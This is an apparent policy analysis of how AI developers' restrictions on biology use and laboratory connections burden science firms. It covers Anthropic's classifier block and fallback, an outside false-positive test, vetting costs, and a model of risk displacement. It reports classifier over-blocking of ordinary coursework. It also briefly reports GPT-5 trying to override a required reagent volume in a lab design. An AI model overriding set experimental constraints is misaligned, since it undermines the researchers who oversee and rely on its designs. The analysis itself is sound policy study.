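Investors may also care more about whether the rules will change than about the average delay. A start-up can plan for a known 4-hour review by hiring staff or adjusting its prices. It can't plan as easily for a developer removing laboratory access next year, so investors might demand better terms or wait to invest. There is no good estimate of this cost, but a developer could reduce it with little effort by publishing its criteria and giving notice before changing them.

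### What a laboratory gets in return for review

Human reviewers also catch mistakes, so a careful laboratory would pay for some of this review even without a restriction. QuEra's specialist kept its agent from wasting effort, and Genentech's researchers stopped theirs from making a problem worse. QuEra found its agent too cautious at times but preferred that to one that was not cautious enough.

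The Boston project gives a rough idea of how much a routine check might save. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates, and only after the laboratory had run them. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override a required volume. In the other, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so no protein formed. A person might have caught both errors, but checking all the plates at ten minutes each would have taken 80 hours. Stopping a full plate would have saved less than 8 millilitres of reaction mixture, worth about $13 at the price of the earlier best recipe, plus plasticware and machine time. The team dealt with the first error more cheaply, by adding a rule to the software that checked each design.

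Review makes more sense when a mistake could destroy a rare sample or injure someone. Automatic checks can handle some of these cases without making anyone wait, though they guard against accidents rather than misuse. The Carnegie Mellon team deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes a similar hardware check that researchers at Duke University and the National Quantum Laboratory in Maryland built for an agent that writes control code.

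Many laboratories may already require some form of sign-off. At the University of Washington, an agent monitors a DNA-copying reaction and prompts the researcher to decide whether to stop it. QuEra has written rules for what must happen before an agent touches the code that controls its computers. For laboratories like these, a developer's approval rule might add almost no delay if the developer accepted the existing procedure. It is unclear how common such procedures are or how long approvals usually take. QuEra's overnight pauses show that a 16-hour wait is plausible, but it may not be typical.

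The delay also depends on who gives the approval. A laboratory's own scientists can decide quickly because they know the experiment and are already in the building. They can prevent accidents, and perhaps misuse by a single colleague, but a laboratory that wanted to make a weapon would approve its own work. An outside reviewer could refuse, but would need time to understand the experiment and access to data that a drug company may want to keep secret. The 4-hour review is therefore most realistic when a laboratory's own scientists give the approval, which does the least to stop a malicious customer.

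## What happened when Anthropic blocked most biology requests?

There has been no general ban on connecting AI agents to laboratories, so the closest real case is Anthropic's block on biology requests from its own customers. No common rule required its competitors to do the same. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable public model, and sent almost all biology requests to a weaker one. Scientists were complaining by the next day. Anthropic narrowed the block in August but kept it for professional research, and it later put similar limits on a second line of models.

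### How the classifier and the fallback worked

Fable 5 launched on 9 June with new classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. When a classifier flagged a biology request, Fable did not answer it. Anthropic's apps passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and showed the user a notice. This rerouting is called a fallback. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 could take such requests because it lacked the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones.

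Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking more. Well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research without mentioning a weapon, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene-therapy companies need such predictions because they use the virus to deliver treatments, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

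A classifier learns which requests to block from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls its constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a scale from clearly benign requests, through dual-use ones, to clearly harmful ones. Dual-use requests could serve either purpose; making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. The classifier is meant to block both dual-use and harmful requests. It also blocks some requests that are very likely benign but close to dual-use, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin. At launch, this margin covered almost all of biology.

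Anthropic chose the wide margin to save time. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, for programmers and financial analysts as well as biologists. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended the choice, arguing that the practical alternative to an occasional fallback was using Opus all the time.

That argument holds for biologists too, up to a point. The release left them with Opus for biology, as before, and gave them Fable for everything else. They lost out only compared with having the unblocked model, but that loss may have been large. Anthropic, which sells the model, reported that its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time in blinded comparisons. It also reported that, according to its protein designers, Mythos 5 sped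 up parts of drug design about tenfold.

### Complaints and the 5% figure

The first complaints were about elementary questions. Reporters at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable handed off questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer, according to Silicon Canals. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier was triggered at the start of new programming sessions, even when the only message was "Hello". Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

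In the "Hello" case, the classifiers may have reacted to the user's files rather than the greeting. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A disease modeller's project folder is probably full of biology, and the programming tool may have loaded some of it before the greeting. A laboratory agent would have the same problem, because it reads protocols and results throughout a run.

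Some of the anger was about a separate safeguard, which made Fable less useful to people developing advanced AI models without telling them. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, from pharmaphorum, reports that Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, complained that Fable would refuse people who work on AI for cancer. His post also attacked the separate safeguard. Anthropic expected that safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and within days it agreed to make it visible. The biology fallback had been visible from the start, at least in the apps. A hidden safeguard would be much worse for a laboratory than a visible one, since staff could spend weeks looking for a fault in their experiment.

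Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. (Silicon Canals misquotes this as "more than 95%", which is a reason to treat its second-hand account of the press tests with some care.) The average includes every kind of user and every kind of safeguard, so we can infer little from it about biologists. If 3% of sessions involved biology and all of them fell back, and another 1% fell back because of cybersecurity, the average would be 4%. That fits Anthropic's figure, even though every biologist would be affected.

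### The independent measurement

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated report from outside Anthropic, measures how often Fable 5's safeguards blocked harmless questions in different subjects. It compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch, so it probably describes the classifier before the August update. The tester put 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, to both models, with a separate session for each question. Opus answered all 120, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43.

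| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Anthropic blocked 43 of the 60 questions in biology, chemistry and medicine, or 72%. This figure is more useful than the overall rate of 36%, which depends on how many mathematics and philosophy questions the tester included. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about infrared spectroscopy. If each question independently had a 72% chance of being blocked, an agent that asked three would have about a 2% chance of getting all three through.

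The author also emphasises that high-school biology did worse than virology. This could easily be luck, because with 15 questions in each subject, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the classifier treated the two subjects alike. The tester used the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random sample, and exam questions aren't much like a drug company's work.

The tester used version 2.1.161 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but Fable 5 requires version 2.1.170 or later, according to mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code*. The old version might explain why the tester got error messages instead of answers from Opus. It is less likely to explain the block rate, because the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and none of the 45 mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions sent through the same software were blocked.

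The main result is credible even though the author is anonymous. The test lists its questions, scripts and individual outcomes so that others can repeat it, and the result agrees with Anthropic's statement that it blocked almost all biology. It is good evidence that the launch classifier blocked ordinary coursework, but it can't show how often a working laboratory lost something it needed.

The test does support one of Anthropic's reassurances. Constellation Research reported that in June the company told users Opus should give a helpful answer to most blocked biology questions. Opus at least answered every question in the test, so students lost little when their request fell back to Opus, but they got no answer when they saw the error message instead.

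### How one blocked call can halt a run

Many agent systems divide a job among several copies of a model. A lead agent might assign one subagent to read the literature, a second to analyse yesterday's data and a third to write instructions for a liquid handler. If the first subagent opens an article about viral vectors and triggers the classifier, it returns an error instead of a summary. Unless the lead agent's software has instructions for handling that error, the whole run stops, even though nothing was wrong with the data analysis or the robot script. The anonymous tester warned that a single error could halt a parent session. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* likewise reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

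The automatic fallback should prevent this, but it is on by default only in Anthropic's own apps. Customers who call Fable from their own software, as an autonomous-science firm would, have to set it up themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, along with a note of why the model stopped. Software that checks only the code might carry on without an answer. The classifier can also stop a reply partway through, which could leave a list of robot commands incomplete. Coded checks like those in the Boston protein project would probably catch an incomplete design, but not every laboratory has them.

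Even when the fallback works, users may not know which model produced an answer. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back, and changing back may trigger the classifier again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai. People testing Fable had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus. A laboratory comparing two rounds of experiments could miss a switch and attribute a difference in results to a new recipe when the change of model caused it.

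Anthropic also charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before any reply, which it says discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It then charges separately for the answer from Opus, but refunds part of the cost of this second attempt. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the units of text by which developers bill), a blocked request containing 100,000 tokens of laboratory records would cost about $1. These charges would add up for an agent that kept retrying.

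### The August update

Anthropic put a revised biology classifier into its own apps and platform on 6 August and announced it the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were to get it later. Over several weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

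The change mainly benefited patients, students and clinicians, as Fable could now interpret a blood test or explain how a cell works. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, now the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

In September, Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction in how often benign requests about elementary biology and medicine trigger the safeguards. Under that description, the figure doesn't cover professional research, so a drug company could have seen almost no change even though the total number of fallbacks had dropped sharply.

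False-positive rates also leave out some of the burden. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content it is not meant to block. Because the classifier is meant to block dual-use research, sending a chemist who is designing a cancer drug to Opus counts as a correct result, however harmless the request. Anthropic said in September that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. That may be true, but those rates don't include harmless requests like the chemist's.

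Anthropic said in the update that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish the rate of missed harmful requests before or after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 85% cut came from a better classifier or from Anthropic accepting more risk. The launch announcement reported that an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a general method of getting past the safeguards. But Anthropic described that work under its cybersecurity classifiers, so it is weak evidence about biology.

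### The block moves down the product range

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biological safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains the risk judgement behind them. The company concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

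The next change affected people who had avoided the block by choosing Opus. Opus 5 has no biology fallback, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable at long, original research. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable and has biology classifiers similar to Fable's, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers may reflect Opus 5.5's skill at protein design. With its safeguards off, it scored 82.6% on Anthropic's protein-design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*.

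Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the model kept strong biology safeguards. By then, Anthropic had expanded its verification programme for life scientists.

| Model or update | Biology requests that fall back | Model that answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Almost all | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, August update | A large share of dual-use research, plus a safety margin | Opus 5 |
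| Fable 5.1, September | As after the August update | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Dual-use research, under classifiers similar to Fable's | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November | Many biology queries | Opus 5 |

The block has probably put researchers without verification at a greater disadvantage since August, even though Anthropic has not widened it on Fable. Fable has improved, while blocked biology requests have kept going to Opus 5. On a general set of scientific tasks for agents, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference small enough to be chance, so at first the fallback model was about as good for that kind of work. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The tasks cover more than biology, but the scores suggest that a fixed fallback falls further behind with each release.

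A limit on laboratory connections that depends on a model's abilities could spread in the same way. If Anthropic applied the limit only to its most capable model, a cloud lab could use the next one down until a new version of that model was capable enough to need the same limit. The lab would then have to stay on the older version, pass a customer check or switch to another developer. Today's exemption is therefore likely to shrink, which makes it risky for a firm to plan its business around it.

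### Why instruments are a different problem

The block restricted answers to biology requests but not access to laboratory instruments, so a laboratory could still have used Opus to plan a biology experiment and send the commands to a robot. None of the complaints above concerned a stopped machine or a spoiled sample. The case therefore offers no direct evidence on how long human approval would take or how much a ban would cost a cloud lab.

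Physical commands also have no obvious equivalent of Opus, the weaker model that can usually offer something useful when Fable declines a question. If a developer refuses to let an agent operate a liquid handler, switching to a less intelligent agent doesn't solve the problem, because the developer is worried about the physical act as well as the quality of the reasoning. The closest fallback is a person who reads the design and starts the machine.

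The timing also differs. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the block in place, so nobody had yet built a laboratory around the model. Laboratories have already connected models to their equipment, so restricting those connections would take away something they use. Anthropic's argument that a broad block brought the release forward would not apply to these existing connections, though it would apply if a developer restricted connections only on a new model that it would otherwise have held back.

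The order in which Anthropic relaxed the block is more informative. Within about eight weeks, it could distinguish a patient's question from a virologist's by the text alone. It could not distinguish a well-meaning virologist from a malicious one this way, since both may ask for exactly the same thing, so for virologists it turned to checks on the customer. A developer that restricted laboratory connections would probably find the easy exemptions just as quickly. It could exempt lasers and dye tests in the first revision, while firms whose agents design proteins or work with viruses would wait for verification.

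It is not known how customers responded. Silicon Canals suggested that each day of overblocking made competing models more attractive to biotechnology companies, which is plausible, but it gave no figures. Even Anthropic might struggle to measure the effect from its own records. Between the launch and the August update, it suspended access to Fable 5 for everyone and later restored it, so a biologist who left that summer might have left because of the classifier or because the model was unavailable. Comparing biology customers with programmers over the same weeks would help separate these causes, since the suspension affected both groups and the biology block mainly affected biology customers.

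## Which firms would bear most of the cost?

Small autonomous-science firms that rent their model would probably lose the most from a connection restriction, relative to their size. Cloud labs would also be vulnerable, because they depend on their customers' access as well as their own. A large drug company might lose more money in total, but it has compliance staff to handle the vetting and many uses for AI that don't involve instruments. This ranking rests partly on assumed figures, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish how many applicants they refuse or how long approval takes.

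| | Autonomous-science start-ups | Cloud labs | Large drug companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one developer | High if the product runs on one rented model | Low for the robots, higher for orders that agents place | Low to moderate, since much of the work is documents and analysis |
| Ability to pass vetting | Weak, with few people to fill the required roles | Fair, since they already question customers | Strong |
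| Ability to switch | Often quick, but the next-best model may be worse | Can accept orders from any model, but can't make customers switch | Slow for regulated work, though some already have a second supplier |
| Cost of delay | Uses up limited cash | Leaves expensive machines idle | Small next to the length of a drug programme |

### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for a programme, separate from GPT-Rosalind, that gives approved organisations access to OpenAI's general models for biology. The form asks for much the same misconduct procedures, insider controls and named safety lead. Customers must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, and agree to cover third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms.

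Much of this work costs about the same for ten users as for a hundred. Suppose the policies, the paperwork and the safety lead's time cost a start-up $60,000 a year, and background checks and access reviews add $500 for each user. A drug company's version would be more elaborate, so the table uses a fixed cost five times as high.

| | Ten-person start-up | Large drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 2,000 |
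| Fixed cost | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of checking users | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $65,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Yearly research budget | $3 million | $5 billion |
| Share of budget | 2.2% | 0.026% |

The drug company pays 20 times as much, but the start-up pays a share of its budget about 80 times larger. This gap depends on the size of the fixed cost. If the start-up could meet the requirements for $6,000 plus the cost of the user checks, it would spend less than 0.4% of its budget. A developer could therefore remove much of the disadvantage by supplying template policies and accepting a part-time safety lead.

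Some requirements are hard for a very small firm to meet at any price. OpenAI gives "separation of duties" as an example of an insider control, which usually means that the person who grants access isn't the one who audits it. Mithril Medicine, which was working on muscular dystrophy, had one full-time employee, Cody Tranbarger, and so had nobody to divide these duties with. According to NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic*, he used Claude to organise contracts, logistics and experiments across 11 outside laboratories, and had promising results in mice in under 18 months. Applicants tick the statements on the form that apply to them, and it is unclear whether missing one would disqualify them.

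Waiting also costs a small firm more. If a customer check takes two weeks, a start-up with 18 months of cash uses up 2.6% of it while it waits. OpenAI estimates that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years from finding a target to US approval, so two weeks is less than 0.4% of a drug company's programme. A start-up that could do nothing else during those two weeks would spend about $115,000, more than the table's figure for a year of vetting. Most start-ups would have other work to do, so the real loss would be smaller.

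### Start-ups that rent a model and start-ups that train one

A start-up doesn't need a developer's permission to use a model it trained itself, but many such firms also use other developers' models. EvolutionaryScale builds its own AI models of biology and also uses Anthropic's models to reason about biological data, according to a testimonial in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*. Axiom is building AI to predict whether drugs are toxic, and its scientists use Claude agents to query databases and test correlations. Owning a specialised model would protect either firm only in part, because the firm would still need something to plan the work and operate other software.

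Edison Scientific, which develops AI agents for research, appears on the same page. Its chief technology officer, Andrew White, calls Claude Opus 4.5 "a great choice for computational biology". This suggests that Edison uses a rented model, though it may use others too. Edison also developed BixBench, a test of practical bioinformatics on which OpenAI reported a pass rate of 75.1% for GPT-Rosalind, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. A firm with its own test can find out fairly quickly whether another developer's model is good enough for its work.

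Tetsuwan Scientific has connected Anthropic's hardware standard to its robots, so restrictions on either the model or the connection could affect it. Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Medra are also building automated laboratories, but it is unclear how much they depend on rented models or whether any of them has a private agreement about access. Their funding also matters, because a company with hundreds of millions of dollars could hire a compliance team or train its own model, while a ten-person company would struggle to do either.

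Switching is easier for a start-up than for a company with years of validated software, but the start-up may have to accept a worse model. Alfredo Andere, who co-founded a company that makes a bioinformatics agent, says the company compared half a dozen platforms and found Claude clearly the best.

Results from firms that work closely with a developer suggest what an excluded competitor might miss. BigHat Biosciences combined Claude with automated laboratory equipment and tested about 1,010 antibody variants in ten weeks, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*. The best cancer-targeting version bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original. Divergence Labs produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month, and in early tests three of them seemed better than the standard medicine at removing an allergy-related molecule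 from immune cells. Anthropic chose these partners and publicised the results, so an average customer would probably gain less. It is also unclear how much BigHat would have achieved with its automated equipment alone.

### Cloud labs need two permissions

A cloud lab that builds an AI agent into its ordering software needs permission from the agent's developer to run it. The lab also needs customers whose own agents are allowed to place orders, and it cannot control whether those customers pass vetting.

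A cloud lab with high fixed costs can lose most of its profit without losing many customers. Suppose a lab has $10 million in yearly sales, a fifth of it from orders placed by agents, and spends $9 million, of which $8 million goes to robots, rent and staff that it can't quickly cut. If customers responsible for half of the agents' orders fail vetting or never apply, the lab loses $1 million in sales. Its costs fall by only $100,000, so its yearly profit drops from $1 million to $100,000. The loss would be smaller if some customers placed the same orders by hand, and agents may account for far less than a fifth of orders today.

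Cloud labs could be useful to an AI developer because they see the protocol, the materials and the customer. A developer could approve a cloud lab once and let any agent submit orders there, provided the lab verified each customer. There are only about three main commercial services, so the developer would need about three approvals instead of one for every small biotechnology firm, and those firms would avoid much of the fixed cost. OpenAI's biology terms include no such arrangement. The developer would have to set a standard and audit labs' compliance, since a cloud lab earns nothing from an order it refuses.

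### Do large drug companies get in first?

The early users OpenAI named for GPT-Rosalind suggest they might. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* lists four "qualified customers" at launch: the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI* adds the chip company Nvidia and a university pharmacy school as collaborators, and neither list includes a small start-up.

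Novo Nordisk doesn't appear on either list. TechTarget reported that the company had announced a drug-discovery partnership with OpenAI that same week, but the partnership was separate, so it isn't evidence that Novo Nordisk had early access to GPT-Rosalind.

These lists are weak evidence of who received access. Companies launching a product usually name their most famous customers, and OpenAI could have approved start-ups without mentioning them. However, by starting with enterprise customers, OpenAI did favour organisations that already had administrators and formal security controls.

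Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six partners. Four are smaller biotechnology firms, one is a large drug company (Bristol Myers Squibb), and one is an investor setting up a new drug company (The Column Group). Small firms can evidently get a developer's attention, but these were close research partnerships, so they are weak evidence of what happens to an ordinary applicant.

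Large drug companies are also less exposed because of how they use the models. Sanofi's internal assistant runs on Claude, and about 60,000 employees use it every day, in departments from research to human resources. Bristol Myers Squibb has used Claude to assess plans for clinical trials. A connection restriction would affect neither use. Novo Nordisk works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives it a second supplier and some bargaining power. These companies' exposure could grow, however. Genentech's head of research, Aviv Regev, says the company is using Claude to lay the foundation for autonomous laboratories.

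### Universities and firms outside the United States

Academic groups may find vetting easier than start-ups do, because they usually belong to a university with misconduct procedures and research administrators. But they have less money to pay for a way around a restriction. Anthropic's credits, up to $50,000 per project, help with costs, but in August the biology block still applied to these groups.

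Firms outside the United States may have to wait for access even if they would pass every check. OpenAI took almost five months to open GPT-Rosalind to organisations in other countries. When the US government lifted a weeks-long export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it still limited Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. A European biotechnology firm could pay the full fixed cost of compliance and still be unable to apply for access.

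### When the developer is also a competitor

Anthropic sells models to drug developers and has begun to develop drugs itself. It runs some physical experiments at its laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and others with outside partners, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*. It has confirmed that it bought Coefficient Bio, but not the reported price of about $400 million in shares. Coefficient was eight months old, had fewer than ten employees and used AI to plan drug research and identify new drug opportunities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup*. In July, Anthropic bought Mithril, and Tranbarger says Mithril's programmes are now the first in Anthropic's drug pipeline.

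Anthropic denies that this makes it a rival. Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, told Reuters that the company was "not competing with pharma and biotech companies" that bring drugs to market. He said it was not running clinical trials for now and was focusing on needs that industry would not address. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Reuters reports that Anthropic keeps customers' data walled off, but two people familiar with its work said customers might still worry that it would learn from their drug programmes.

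This account should reassure large drug companies more than start-ups. Mithril was a start-up working on a rare disease, so small firms pursue some of the work that Anthropic describes as neglected. Small firms also often stop before late-stage trials and license their discoveries to a larger company. Deutscher (2026) infers in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that Anthropic may plan to do the same. If she is right, Anthropic would offer drug companies the same kind of product that many of its smaller customers offer them. The limit on clinical trials may not last, since Anthropic says one of Mithril's candidates could be ready for human trials as soon as late 2028.

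Other developers have similar conflicts. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. OpenAI has agreed to buy Orchestra Bio, which sells AI agents that track the timelines of drug programmes, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*. That purchase puts OpenAI in competition more with software start-ups than with drug companies.

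A developer in this position could hurt a rival by refusing or delaying its application. It could also learn about the rival's plans from the application, since OpenAI's form asks what research the customer intends to do. Or it could use a better model than the one it sells. Deutscher reports that when Mythos 5.1 designed 12 molecules to bind to a target, half worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. At those rates, a firm without Mythos would have to make 40 to 60 molecules to get six that worked. Twelve is a small sample, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger.

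There appears to be no public case of a developer refusing a customer to protect its own drug programme. The nearest dispute concerns credit for a discovery. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had used Claude extensively for his doctoral research in Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described essentially the same finding, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The similarity doesn't prove that Anthropic used his data, because two groups can make the same discovery independently. But the dispute helps explain why a start-up might hesitate to give a developer its unpublished results.

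Anthropic also has good reason not to abuse its position, because large drug companies are valuable customers that could take their business elsewhere. Anthropic's biology block in June covered almost everyone, including firms it did not compete with, so safety explains the block better than competition does. But a rule that applies to all customers can help a developer whose own scientists are exempt.

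One answer is to have an outside body do the vetting. A start-up would give its research plans to that body, and the developer would learn only whether the firm had passed. If several developers accepted the result, the firm would also pay the fixed cost only once. On the earlier figures, a start-up seeking access to three developers' models would pay $60,000 in fixed costs instead of $180,000, assuming that separate applications shared none of the work. Developers would have to make sure the scheme complied with competition law.

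Outside vetting would remove only part of the conflict, because the developer would still decide which models need approval and what its classifiers block. OpenAI's terms let it suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund, so a firm could pass the outside check and lose access to the model a month later. The outside body would need to hear appeals against suspensions as well as applications, with an exception for emergencies.

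### What firms have lost so far

Most of the documented harm is lost access. Anthropic's safeguards blocked harmless biology questions, GPT-Rosalind's terms exclude some commercial products, and firms outside the United States had to wait. The financial harm is still a prediction. It is unclear whether any start-up, cloud lab or drug company has published its losses from a developer's restriction, and the dollar figures above for vetting and lost orders are illustrations.

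Firms may stay silent about their losses even if those losses are large. A start-up seeking investment has little reason to announce that its main supplier has turned it down, and a firm that depends on Anthropic may not want to criticise it in public. But firms that want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing approval rates and waiting times for firms of different sizes, which would show whether ten-person companies wait longer or are refused more often.

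## When does one developer's restriction reduce risk, and when does it only move it?

Science firms bear the costs of a connection restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer. They get some security in return if dangerous activity stops or goes through checks. But risk may increase if that activity moves to a permissive provider, meaning a developer or host that allows what a more careful one restricts. The outcome depends mainly on who moves and how much more dangerous they are at the new provider.

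### The argument against acting alone

Suppose one careful developer bans agents from operating laboratory instruments and its competitors do not. The competitors' models are almost as good, and a laboratory can change models in a few days. Honest customers switch, and their payments help a less careful developer improve its product. Hostile users switch too, and nobody at the new provider reads their requests, closes their accounts or warns the authorities. The ban has cost science firms money, weakened the careful developer and made an attack somewhat more likely.

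Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own conduct in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if others don't.

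The research organisation GovAI describes another of Anthropic's reasons in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had become dangerously capable would have triggered very costly measures, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A connection restriction that began at a set capability level could create the same incentive.

But Anthropic's argument is about pausing development, which would put all of a company's products at a disadvantage. Restricting agents' connections to laboratories affects far fewer customers. In the same policy, Anthropic plans to keep its safeguards against biological weapons whatever other companies do, so it evidently thinks some restrictions are worthwhile even if customers can switch to less careful developers.

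In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) applies the argument to access to AI models in general. Gomes argues that restrictions push people who have no supervised alternative towards informal channels and foreign providers with less oversight. Supervised access would keep more of them where someone can audit their activity, though those determined to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes is writing about open-weight models, and the evidence concerns chip smuggling and employees using forbidden chatbots, not biology.

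### How much displacement is too much?

A simple model shows when the argument holds. Let λ, the displacement rate, be the share of restricted activity that moves to another provider. Let r_A be the risk per unit of activity at the careful developer before the restriction, and r_B the risk per unit at the permissive provider. Let r_C be the average risk per unit across activity that stops, which carries no risk, and activity that passes checks, which still carries some.

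Before the restriction, the risk of one unit of activity is r_A. Afterwards, it is:

(1 − λ) × r_C + λ × r_B

If r_B is greater than r_C, the restriction lowers total risk only when:

λ < (r_A − r_C) / (r_B − r_C)

The numerator is the risk that the restriction removes from each unit of activity that doesn't move to another developer. The denominator is the extra risk from each unit that moves instead of stopping or passing checks.

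The following numbers are illustrative, since there are no good measurements of these risks. If r_A = 1, r_C = 0.2 and r_B = 2, the fraction is 0.8/1.8, or 44%, so the restriction increases total risk only if more than 44% of the activity moves. If 20% moves, total risk falls from 1 to 0.56. If 70% moves, it rises to 1.46.

If r_B equals r_A, the fraction equals 1, so the restriction reduces risk whenever λ is below 100%. A hostile user who moves to an equally risky provider is as dangerous as before, and each one who gives up or fails a check lowers the total risk. A critic who claims that a restriction backfires therefore has to show that the activity becomes more dangerous after it moves, and that enough of it moves.

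The table gives the highest displacement rate at which the restriction doesn't increase total risk, with r_A fixed at 1.

| Risk after stopping or passing checks (r_C) | r_B = 1 | r_B = 1.2 | r_B = 2 | r_B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (strong checks) | 100% | 80% | 44% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 71% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 (weak checks) | 100% | 33% | 9% | 2% |

The risk at the permissive provider depends on how much its model helps hostile users and how often the provider catches misuse. Suppose its model gives a hostile user 60% as much help as the careful developer's, and that the careful developer catches half of all hostile projects in time even without the restriction, while the permissive provider catches none. Then r_B is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and with strong checks the restriction reduces risk unless more than 80% of the activity moves. If the permissive provider's model gives 90% as much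 help, r_B rises to 1.8 and the limit falls to 50%.

When a check is weak, a small amount of displacement can cancel its benefit. For example, requiring approval from a laboratory's own scientists would barely hinder a laboratory that wanted to make a weapon. With r_C at 0.9 and r_B at 2, such a rule would increase risk if just a tenth of the activity moved. It might not displace that much, though, since a hostile laboratory has little reason to leave over a rule it can satisfy by itself.

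### Honest customers and hostile users

Almost all of the risk comes from a few users, but the calculation so far treats every unit of activity as equally dangerous. Suppose a restriction affects 1,000 customers. 995 are honest and pose no risk, and five are hostile and pose a risk of 1 each. The other values are the same as in the worked example.

| Who leaves | Overall displacement rate | Total risk before | Total risk after |
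|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honest customers and 4 hostile users | 10% | 5 | 8.2 |
| 600 honest customers and 1 hostile user | 60% | 5 | 2.8 |

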